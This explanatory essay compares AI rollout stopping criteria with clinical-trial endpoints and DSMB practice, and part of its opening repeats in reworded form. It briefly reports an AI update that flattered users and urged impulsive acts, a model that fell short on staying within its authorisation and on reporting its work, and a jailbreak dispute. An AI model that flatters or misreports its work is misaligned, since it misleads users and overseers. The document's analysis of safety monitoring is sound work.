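# Endpoints and Harm Signals for Halting an AI Model Rollout

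## What it means to halt a rollout, and what a stopping criterion consists of

AI developers often release a new model version through a staged rollout, giving it to a small share of users first and widening access in steps while watching for trouble at each one. A halt is any action that stops further exposure to the model: freezing the rollout where it stands, returning to the previous version, restricting access, or withdrawing the model. The decision may fall to the developer, an independent board, or a regulator. A stopping criterion is a statement of the evidence that would lead them to halt. Medical researchers routinely write such criteria into their trials before they have any results, but AI developers have written few.

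### How a staged rollout works

Suppose a developer has a general-purpose chatbot that 100 million people use for homework, code, recipes and personal advice. The developer has trained a new version and plans to give it to 1% of users, then 10%, then 100%. In the first week, 1 million people use the new version and 99 million use the old one. If nothing alarming turns up, the developer expands the release to 10 million people and, after another review, to everyone.

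The old and new versions run side by side on the company's servers, and software directs each user's requests to one or the other, so the company can widen access largely by changing the share of requests sent to the new version. *Statement 36* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance on government AI systems recommends that agencies plan the rollout and the rollback (the return to the old version) together, shift traffic between the two versions, and run health checks before sending any requests to the new one. Those checks test whether the system is up and stable, so a model can pass all of them and still give terrible advice.

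A developer can halt a rollout this way only if it keeps control of the model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) describes a restricted release in which people use the model only through an interface the provider controls, so the provider can limit and monitor its use. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and there is no longer a traffic split to change. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) left open models out of *Deployment corrections*, their framework for responding to dangers that emerge after release, because they thought restrictions on such models were largely unenforceable.

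Developers release in stages to expose few people while they know least about the new version, but they learn little about rare harms from a small stage. Suppose the assistant's new version seriously harms one user in ten million each week. On average, that means one case every ten weeks with 1 million users, one a week with 10 million, and ten a week with 100 million. A first stage with no cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a stopping criterion that expired at full release would expire just as cases began to appear.

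Real rollouts can move much faster than this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company first ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old. OpenAI then began the rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, when every user already had the update, and by Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

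### What a developer can halt

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the available measures into shutdown and limits on particular users, frequency of use, features, and uses. Limiting how often people can use a model slows exposure without ending it, so it is a halt only in a loose sense. For the assistant, these measures reduce to four options.

The mildest way to halt a rollout is to freeze its expansion. If a developer with 100 million users stops at 10%, 10 million people go on using the new version, so the freeze protects only the other 90 million. A company can also freeze wider access before anything has gone wrong with a particular model. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve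 safety*.

The developer can also switch off one feature, such as web browsing, the ability to operate other software, or customer fine-tuning (further training for a customer's own purposes), and leave ordinary conversation alone. Or it can cut off some users, either by blocking those it suspects of misuse or, more drastically, by removing everyone who isn't on an approved list. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping such a list for customers like emergency services, whose work could suffer badly if the model became unavailable.

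The last option is to halt the whole model, either by returning everyone to the previous version or by withdrawing it without a replacement. Rollback is less disruptive, but it assumes that the old version doesn't have the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for cases in which a developer has to pull earlier versions too. Full withdrawal can break other companies' products, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more as that dependence grows. This is a good argument for deciding early, while the assistant is at 1% and its developer can halt with little disruption to anyone.

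A halt for one group can become a halt for everyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explained that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, while its other models stayed available.

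### How a clinical trial does the same job

In a trial of a new heart drug, a computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or a placebo, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Before the first patient joins, the investigators write the protocol that governs the trial. It specifies who may take part, the dose, how long the investigators will follow each person, and the endpoint, which is the outcome they will use to judge the drug. The endpoint might be death from any cause.

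The protocol also specifies when anyone may look at the results. If nobody looked until the end, patients could keep dying from a drug whose danger was visible a year earlier. Checking constantly and stopping whenever the results look bad would also be a mistake, because chance alone will make a harmless drug look dangerous at some point. So investigators schedule a few interim analyses, and statisticians set stopping boundaries that account for the repeated looks.

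The doctors running the trial do not see these interim figures, and the company that makes the drug usually doesn't either. A separate statistician prepares them for a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), an independent committee of physicians and statisticians, often with an ethicist, with no stake in the product. The board meets in private, compares the two groups and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but if it ignored the recommendation, it would have to justify that to regulators and ethics committees.

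The board works from a stopping rule, a written rule for what evidence leads to a halt at each look at the data. Investigators agree on it before the results exist, and most of its value comes from that timing, because nobody can choose the standard after seeing the results. The board still uses judgement, and may weigh an unexpected side effect or news from another trial alongside the rule. But its members argue about whether to depart from a standard that everybody accepted in advance, which is a much narrower question than what the standard should have been.

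### The five parts of a stopping criterion

Any stopping criterion, in medicine or elsewhere, needs five parts:

- the event that people count;
- the exposure by which they divide the count to get a rate, such as patients, users or conversations;
- the comparator, meaning whatever they judge that rate against;
- the threshold at which the difference becomes too large;
- the action that follows.

In the heart trial, these might be deaths, years of patient follow-up, the placebo group, the boundary at each interim look, and stopping treatment with the drug.

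Suppose the assistant's developer writes this rule: *if, in any week, confirmed cases of the new version encouraging self-harm reach twice the previous version's rate, return all users to the previous version within 24 hours.* The rule is incomplete because the developer has forgotten to choose an exposure.

In the first week the 99 million people on the old version hold ten conversations each, 990 million in all, and reviewers confirm 1,980 cases. The new version is more engaging. Its 1 million users hold twenty conversations each, 20 million in all, and reviewers confirm 40 cases. Per conversation the two versions are identical, at 2 cases per million. Per user the new version is twice as bad, at 40 per million against 20. A developer who divides by conversations carries on to 10%, and one who divides by users rolls back. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake. (I would guess that a team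 with a launch date to meet finds conversations the more natural unit.)

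## What it means to halt a rollout, and what a stopping criterion consists of

AI developers often release a new version of a model through a staged rollout, giving it to a small share of users first and widening access in steps while watching for trouble at each one. A halt is any action that stops further exposure to the model: freezing the rollout where it stands, returning to the previous version, restricting access, or withdrawing the model. The developer, an independent board or a regulator may make the decision. A stopping criterion is a statement of the evidence on which they would halt. Medical researchers routinely write such criteria into their trials before they have any results, but AI developers have written few.

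### How a staged rollout works

For example, a developer might have a general-purpose chatbot that 100 million people use for homework, code, recipes and personal advice, and plan to release a new version in stages. In the first week, 1% of users (1 million people) get the new version and the other 99 million keep the old one. If nothing alarming turns up, the developer expands the release to 10% of users and then, after another check, to everyone.

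The old and new versions run side by side on the company's servers, and software directs each user's requests to one or the other, so the company widens access largely by changing the share of requests sent to the new version. In *Statement 36* of its guidance on government AI systems, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies plan the rollout and the rollback (the return to the old version) together, shift traffic between the two versions, and run health checks before sending any requests to the new one. Those checks test whether the system is up and stable, so a model can pass all of them and still give terrible advice.

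A developer can halt a rollout only while it controls the model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) describes a restricted release in which people can use the model only through an interface the provider controls, which lets the provider limit and monitor its use. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and the developer can't stop them by changing the traffic split. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) left open models out of *Deployment corrections*, their framework for responding to dangers that emerge after release, because they thought restrictions on such models were largely unenforceable.

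Staged rollouts expose few people while the developer knows least about the new version, but a small stage reveals little about rare harms. Suppose the assistant's new version seriously harms one user in ten million each week. On average, that means one case every ten weeks with 1 million users, one a week with 10 million, and ten a week with 100 million. A first stage without serious harm is therefore weak evidence that the version is safe, and a stopping criterion that expired at full release would no longer apply when cases began to appear.

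Real rollouts can move much faster than this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company first ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old. It then began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it on the Friday. Staff discovered the problem after the rollout was complete, by monitoring usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives ahead of each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

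### What a developer can halt

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the available measures into limits on particular users, limits on frequency of use, limits on features, limits on uses, and shutdown. A cap on how often people can use a model slows exposure without ending it, so it is a halt only in a loose sense. For the assistant, this gives four options.

The mildest way to halt a rollout is to freeze its expansion. If a developer with 100 million users stops at 10%, 10 million people keep using the new version, so the freeze protects only the 90 million who still have the old one. A company can also freeze wider access before anything has gone wrong with a particular model. At the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security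 measures could keep up with development.

The developer can also switch off one feature, such as the assistant's ability to browse the web or operate other software, or customers' ability to fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), and leave ordinary conversation available. Or it can restrict who uses the model, by blocking people it suspects of misuse or, more drastically, by removing everyone except those on an approved list. O'Brien and colleagues describe using such a list to keep access open for customers like emergency services, whose work could suffer badly without the model.

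The last option is to halt the whole model, either by returning everyone to the previous version or by withdrawing it without a replacement. Rollback is less disruptive, but it assumes that the old version doesn't have the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to pull earlier versions too. Full withdrawal can break other companies' products, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more as that dependence grows. For the assistant's developer, a halt therefore does the least damage at 1%, when there is also the least evidence for one.

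A halt meant for one group of users can end up applying to everyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explained that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, while its other models stayed available.

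### How a clinical trial does the same job

In a trial of a new heart drug, a computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or a placebo, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Before the first patient joins, the investigators write a protocol that sets who may take part, the dose, how long they will follow each person, and the endpoint, which is the outcome they will use to judge the drug. The endpoint might be death from any cause.

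The investigators also decide in advance when anyone may look at the results. If they waited until the end, patients could go on dying from a drug whose danger was visible a year earlier. If they looked constantly and stopped whenever the results looked bad, they could abandon a harmless drug, because chance alone can make it look dangerous at some point. So they schedule a few interim looks, and statisticians set stopping boundaries that account for the repeated looking.

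The doctors running the trial do not see these interim figures, and the company that makes the drug usually doesn't either. A separate statistician prepares them for a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), an independent committee of physicians and statisticians, often with an ethicist, who have no stake in the product. The board meets in private, compares the two groups and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but if it ignored the recommendation, it would have to justify that to regulators and ethics committees.

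The board works from a stopping rule, which states in writing what evidence, at which look at the data, leads to a halt. Investigators agree on the rule before the results exist. Most of its value comes from that timing, because nobody can choose the standard after seeing the results. Boards also use judgement, and may weigh an unexpected side effect or news from another trial alongside the rule. But they are then debating whether to depart from a standard everybody accepted in advance, which is a much narrower question than what the standard should have been.

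### The five parts of a stopping criterion

Any stopping criterion of this sort, in medicine or elsewhere, needs five parts:

- the event that people count;
- the exposure by which they divide the count to get a rate, such as patients, users or conversations;
- the comparator, meaning whatever they judge that rate against;
- the threshold at which the difference becomes too large;
- the action that follows.

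In the heart trial, the parts of the stopping criterion might be deaths, years of patient follow-up, the placebo group, the boundary at each interim analysis, and an end to treatment with the drug.

Suppose the assistant's developer writes this criterion: *if, in any week, confirmed cases of the new version encouraging self-harm reach twice the previous version's rate, return all users to the previous version within 24 hours.* The criterion is incomplete because it doesn't specify the exposure used to calculate the rates.

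In the first week, the 99 million people on the old version hold ten conversations each, or 990 million, and reviewers confirm 1,980 cases. The new version is more engaging, so its 1 million users hold twenty conversations each, or 20 million, and reviewers confirm 40 cases. Both versions have 2 cases per million conversations, but the new version has 40 cases per million users, twice the old version's 20. A developer who uses the per-conversation rate would expand the rollout to 10%, while one who uses the per-user rate would roll it back. Both calculations are correct, but a team with a launch date to meet will probably favor the per-conversation rate because it lets the rollout continue.

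The other parts can fail in the same way. "Encouraging self-harm" needs a definition that two reviewers would apply alike, and someone has to decide whether a dangerous reply that the user ignored counts as a case or only as a near miss. The comparator is sound at 1%, when 99 million people are still using the old version in the same week. At 100%, the developer has only the old version's past record, from a different season and perhaps a different mix of users. A threshold defined only as a doubling would treat 40 cases where the old rate predicts 20 the same as 2 where it predicts 1, and few people would pull a product over the second.

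The action needs more detail than "return all users". Either someone must have the authority to order it at any hour, or software must do it automatically. O'Brien and colleagues see a place for automatic triggers when a failure spreads quickly or a company wants to be sure of honouring a commitment, and for manual ones when the case needs careful thought or the monitoring has missed something.

### Decisions made with a part missing

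In OpenAI's sycophancy episode, the stopping criterion was missing an event. The company had users on the new version and users on the old, so it had an exposure and a comparator. It measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use, and a model that flatters people can do well on all of these. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had decided beforehand how much their doubts should count against good ratings. The company launched, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. This adds to the events that can stop a launch, but doesn't specify how strong such a signal has to be.

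Anthropic and the US administration disagreed about whether a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, was severe enough to justify halting Fable 5, and they had no agreed scale for judging it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts that the Commerce Department issued its order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence was only verbal. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*. In its own announcement, Anthropic wrote that a shared standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks would help developers triage new findings,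 and that it had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, work that started after the halt.

A company can also name the events without disclosing the threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase that CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* put in its headline. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quoted more from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in reporting to users on the work it had done. This was a cancelled launch rather than a halt, because the model had not reached the public, but outsiders face the same difficulty. Jain's remarks contain no figure for the bar, so nobody outside the company can tell how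 far the model fell short or whether models already on sale would meet it.

### Harm signals, and what an ordinary release lacks

A harm signal is any observation that may indicate harm, before anyone has confirmed the harm. There are four kinds for a model already in use. Incident counts cover reported events in which the model may have contributed to injury, loss or other damage. Misuse reports cover people who use the model against others, such as users a developer bans for fraud. User complaints range from a thumbs-down to a message describing real distress. Capability and behaviour findings are cases where the developer or outside researchers discover that a released model can do something dangerous or acts in ways its developer did not intend. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment, tied to dangerous capabilities, among the components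 of the safety policies that AI companies publish.

All four reach the developer in the course of business, but an ordinary AI release has no protocol and little else of what lets a DSMB interpret its data. OpenAI had checks that could block a launch, mostly concerning malicious users, but it described no preset level of complaints or misbehaviour that would require rolling back the GPT-4o update. It also didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so people had no particular reason to watch for one.

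A rollout also usually lacks a lasting control group. An A/B test provides one temporarily, and it can be a good one for the harms the test measures. The rollout then eliminates that group, which took two days in OpenAI's case.

The lack of follow-up is harder to see from inside a company. Trial staff keep checking on their patients, including those who stop taking the drug, because the people who drop out are often the ones it hurt. The assistant's developer sees little beyond conversations. Someone who takes its bad advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital may simply stop logging in, and the developer's data will show only that they stopped using the product. Partnership on AI observed that billions of people use products built on these models, and found a gap in research and policy attention to documenting the models' effects after release. When OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic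 update, it returned ChatGPT's users to the earlier version but described no attempt to find out what had happened to people who took the sycophantic version's advice.

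## Why clinical trials can use hard endpoints such as death

An AI developer has to decide what counts as harm before measuring it. Heart researchers can often avoid that debate by counting deaths. Death is the clearest example of a hard endpoint, an outcome that matters in itself and leaves little room for judgement about whether it happened. Nonfatal outcomes can also be hard endpoints. *Clinical Outcome Assessments in Implant Dentistry Clinical Research* puts tooth loss in the same class as death from any cause, because it needs no interpretation and patients care about it.

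### What makes death usable

Doctors will agree about whether a patient is alive, even if they disagree about whether the patient's pain has worsened since last week. They may still argue about the cause of death, so many investigators count deaths from any cause. *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery* (Vester-Andersen, Waldau and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned Danish trial of closer monitoring after surgery that used this measure. Staff and patients knew who was getting the extra care, which could have biased doctors' opinions of how well patients were recovering, but not the record of who had died within 30 days.

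Investigators can also learn about nearly every death. Denmark's civil registry holds death records for all Danish citizens under a personal identification number, and an independent data manager was to take the trial's deaths from there. A patient who went home and died on day 20 would count even if no doctor on the trial heard about it. A registry also makes deaths hard to hide, because a sponsor that leaves a disappointing trial unpublished still can't remove them from the national records.

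Investigators can tell that a drug is killing people by comparing the death rate among patients taking it with the rate among similar patients on placebo. An individual doctor can't tell, because people with heart disease die suddenly with or without treatment. If a patient dies suddenly while taking a drug meant to prevent sudden death, the doctor will probably conclude that the drug wasn't strong enough.

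Death is also a harm in itself. A drug's manufacturer can argue that a worrying blood test or heart recording may not lead to harm, and sometimes it will be right, but it can't dismiss an increase in deaths that way.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, a common arrhythmia (irregular heart rhythm) that often causes no symptoms. They did this because survivors with these extra beats had about four times the death rate of those without, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for serious arrhythmias. By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, by the manufacturers' estimate,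 reported in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989). Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs prevented deaths. Doctors were relying on the suppression of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research agency, sponsored a trial called CAST to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. A pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats and had found no major toxicity, but it was too small to show an effect on deaths. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors in the full trial, all with arrhythmias that caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first went through a run-in period, in which doctors tried out encainide, flecainide or a third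 drug, moricizine. Patients entered the main trial only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and, according to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, their short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already shown the hoped-for response on the surrogate.

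The primary endpoint was death from arrhythmia, and death from any cause was a secondary endpoint. The investigators designed the trial to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths and tested only for a benefit. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the DSMB asked for stronger evidence before anyone could claim a benefit. It also added an advisory boundary for harm, which its members did not expect to use.

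The board first saw outcomes in September 1988, when the trial had 1,147 patients. In one group 3 of 576 had died suddenly, and in the other 19 of 571. Staff had labelled the groups Drug X and Drug Y, so the board didn't know whether the treated patients were dying less often or more often. It decided not to find out yet, because the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the investigators expected by the end and it planned to meet again in six months.

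The trial's coordinating centre continued to summarise the data monthly, and in late January 1989 it warned NHLBI that the gap was widening. The board learned on a conference call in March that the excess deaths were among patients taking the drugs. It asked staff to check that nobody had swapped the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. The checks confirmed the results, and in April the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

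The *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients taking the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 taking placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs were supposed to prevent arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The board stopped this part of the trial after 15% of the expected events had occurred.

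An ordinary doctor had little chance of noticing any of this. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that after a year, 96% of placebo patients and 93% of drug patients had avoided both cardiac arrest and arrhythmic death. A doctor with 30 such patients on the drugs would have seen about one extra case in a year, among people already at high risk. Patients' complaints wouldn't have helped much either, because fainting, heart failure, angina and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

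The case for stopping the trial in September was weaker than it looked. The split of 3 against 19 would have crossed the advisory boundary for harm, but when staff later searched the clinics, the September figures became 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. Nobody disputed the deaths, but clinics had been slow to report them. DeMets and Friedman point out that the evidence had to be convincing enough to change doctors' habits, or people outside the trial would have gone on taking the drugs. While the board waited, patients in the trial took them for another seven months.

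After the board decided to stop, NHLBI announced the result through the press, and patients called doctors who knew no more than they did. Maloney reported that the doctors were angry, but also that officials thought telling physicians separately would have taken several months, during which more patients might have died. The FDA and the manufacturers restricted both drugs to patients with life-threatening arrhythmias.

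Too few patients had died in the moricizine part of the trial to judge the drug, and the early results leaned slightly in its favour, so the board let that part continue with a new design. In the first trial, every patient had taken a drug during the run-in. More patients seemed to die in that period than the investigators expected, but without a placebo group they couldn't tell whether the drugs were responsible. Under the new design, some patients took a placebo during the run-in. By the final count, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine during the two-week run-in and 3 on placebo, and the board ended the trial in July 1991.

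Trials other than CAST have found evidence of harm. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman) presents nine trials with evidence that the treatment did harm, eight of which ended early.

### What regulators require of a surrogate

According to *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, the International Conference on Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, looks for three kinds of evidence for a surrogate. The surrogate should have a plausible biological link to the outcome, studies of patients should show that it predicts the outcome, and clinical trials should show that when a treatment changes the surrogate, the outcome changes to match. Extra heartbeats had the first two kinds of evidence, but no trial had provided the third before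 CAST, which showed the opposite.

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still fail because the treatment has other effects. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but also killed patients. The investigators couldn't identify the mechanism, but they didn't need to in order to stop the trial. This is why regulators, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, want evidence that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

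A surrogate measured only in survivors can also mislead. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of lorcainide, another drug for arrhythmias, in patients with suspected heart attacks. By the sixth week, 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the survivors whose hearts the investigators could still record, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic, and noted that they hadn't designed the study to assess survival.

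US law recognises two levels of confidence in a surrogate. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, according to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. Reaching that level requires pooling data from multiple studies, according to AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, for serious conditions that existing treatments don't address well. The company is supposed to run further studies to confirm the benefit. The FDA can require those studies to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards, according to the FDA Law Blog.

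An AI developer that treats a low rate of flagged conversations as evidence of safety usually has a plausible reason to link flags to harm, and perhaps some correlation between the two. It would also need past releases in which harm fell when flags did. Even then, a new model could break the connection. If the software flags dangerous advice by its wording, and the new model gives the same advice more gently, flags will fall without any reduction in harm.

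The regulators' requirements apply to claims of benefit. DeMets and Friedman argue that evidence for harm need not be as strong as evidence for benefit, and that a board may stop a trial before the results reach a formal boundary. By the same reasoning, a developer could freeze a rollout because flagged conversations had risen, even if it would not accept a fall in them as grounds for expansion.

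### How trials handle softer harms

Most harms in a trial aren't fatal, so investigators need rules for deciding which ones deserve urgent attention. They start with adverse events, meaning any unfavourable medical occurrence in a patient who has received the treatment, whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused it. Staff therefore record each event and assess its cause later, when they can compare the groups.

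US drug regulations classify an adverse event as serious if it is life-threatening, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or results in death, significant or lasting incapacity, or a birth defect. An event can also qualify if a doctor judges that the patient may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Most of these criteria depend on facts that leave a record. Hospital admission is particularly useful because a doctor outside the trial may decide it, although some hospitals admit patients more readily than others.

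An adverse event's severity is separate from whether it counts as serious. A severe headache that passes in an afternoon usually isn't a serious adverse event, while a mild heart attack that puts someone in hospital is. Cancer investigators commonly grade severity on a US National Cancer Institute scale that runs from grade 1 (mild) through moderate, severe and life-threatening to grade 5 (death), with written descriptions for each type of event.

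Investigators can also combine several outcomes into a composite endpoint, which counts any patient who has at least one of them. *Balanced crystalloids versus saline in the intensive care unit* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2017) used one to compare two types of intravenous fluid. It counted patients who, within 30 days, died in hospital, needed dialysis or a similar treatment for the first time, or finished with at least twice their baseline level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The investigators expected about 15% of patients to meet this definition, which would let a trial of 14,000 patients detect a difference of 1.9 percentage points.

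This composite has to include death because a patient who dies on day 2 can't need dialysis on day 5. If the investigators had counted dialysis alone, a fluid that killed people quickly would have seemed to protect their kidneys. *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* (McCredie and Scales, 2016) describes a similar difficulty in measuring patients' outcomes after cardiac arrest.

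A composite endpoint gives a doubled creatinine level the same weight as a death. Semler and colleagues addressed this problem in their rule for stopping early because one fluid was better. The groups had to differ clearly in the composite and also in either deaths or new dialysis alone, so a difference in creatinine could not stop the trial by itself. A developer that combined complaints and confirmed injuries into one endpoint would also have to decide whether complaints alone could halt a release.

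People can also forget what a composite endpoint contains. In the final CAST results, which DeMets and Friedman reproduce, 63 patients on encainide or flecainide and 26 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest. Doctors resuscitated 8 of these 89 patients, but NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, reported that all 89 had died.

When an outcome requires judgement, investigators often send the reported cases to an adjudication committee, a group of specialists who decide whether each one counts without knowing which treatment the patient received. Typically, staff remove anything from the file that would reveal the treatment, two members separately apply a written definition, and a colleague settles any disagreement. The committee can't correct for cases that a clinic fails to report.

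CAST's primary endpoint needed this kind of judgement, because someone had to decide whether arrhythmia had caused each death. In the final analysis, the investigators attributed 43 cases on the drugs and 16 on placebo to arrhythmia. They attributed another 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo to other heart problems, so counting only arrhythmia would have left out part of the harm. Blinded judgement would also be harder in a chatbot rollout, because the evidence is the conversation itself, and a reviewer who has read enough conversations may recognise the new version by its style.

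### What hard endpoints cost

Hard endpoints are often rare, so investigators need a lot of patients. Azoulay, Lemiale and colleagues (2018), in *High-flow nasal oxygen vs. standard oxygen therapy in immunocompromised patients*, planned a trial to detect a fall in deaths from 30% to 20%. They calculated that they needed 389 patients in each group and 30 months to recruit them. A standard formula gives the same number:

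n ≈ 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 10.5 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of p₁ − p₂.

The formula gives much larger sample sizes for a chatbot. Suppose the old version seriously harms one user in ten million each week and the new version harms two in ten million. The developer would need about 315 million people in each group for a week, assuming it heard about every case. If it had 100 million users and split them evenly between the versions, it would need more than six weeks. With 1% of users on the new version, it would need years.

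Counting deaths from any cause wouldn't solve this. If 0.5% of users die each year, about 100 of the 1 million people on the new version will die in an ordinary week, and chance alone will often move that count by ten in either direction. Five extra deaths a week caused by the model would be a catastrophe, but they would be hard to distinguish from that normal variation.

Hard endpoints can also occur late, after many more people have been exposed. CAST's patients had taken the drugs for ten months on average when the board acted, even though the effect was unusually strong and the patients were at high risk. A harm that takes five years to develop would not appear in a trial that follows patients for one year.

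An endpoint also misses harms that it doesn't include. Semler and colleagues followed patients only until they left hospital or reached 30 days, whichever came first, so they would not have counted the death of someone who went home on day 10 and died on day 12. Trial staff record other adverse events too, but there may be too few of each kind to reveal a difference between groups. Similarly, a chatbot developer whose stopping criterion covers only self-harm would miss harm to users whom the new version persuades to stop taking their medicine.

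### A checklist for AI harm signals

Death as a clinical trial endpoint does well on the first five properties below and less well on the last three. A developer can judge incident counts, misuse reports, complaints or findings about a model's behaviour by the same properties. Adding up the results would be a mistake, because the suppression of irregular heartbeats was easy to count and quick to appear, yet it suggested that drugs were helping patients when they were harming them.

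| Property | Question to ask of an AI harm signal | Death from any cause in CAST | Suppressed heartbeats in CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Would two reviewers, working separately, agree that it happened? | Yes | Yes, from a heart recording |
| Complete | Does someone record it for everyone exposed, including people who stop using the model? | Yes, though some clinics reported late | Only in patients alive to be tested |
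| Hard to hide | Does anyone besides the developer hold a record of it? | Yes | Rarely |
| Comparable | Do reviewers count it the same way among people who don't have the new version? | Yes, after the run-in | Not in the run-in, when everyone took a drug |
| Meaningful | Is it a harm in itself? | Yes | No, and it was a misleading guide to one |
| Frequent | Will enough cases occur at this stage of the rollout to show a difference? | Yes, because the patients were at high risk and the effect was large | Yes, in 75% of the patients who entered the run-in |
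| Prompt | How soon after exposure does it appear, and how soon does the developer hear about it? | Months | During the run-in |
| Broad | Would it pick up a harm that nobody had thought of? | Only if the harm was fatal | No |

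## Why AI deployments have no agreed definition of harm

AI developers have no agreed measure of harm comparable to death in clinical trials. Several organisations and legislatures have defined an AI incident, but they disagree about whether anyone has to be hurt and how badly. Two developers could release the same model, see the same events and halt the rollout at different points because they use different definitions.

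### Four working definitions

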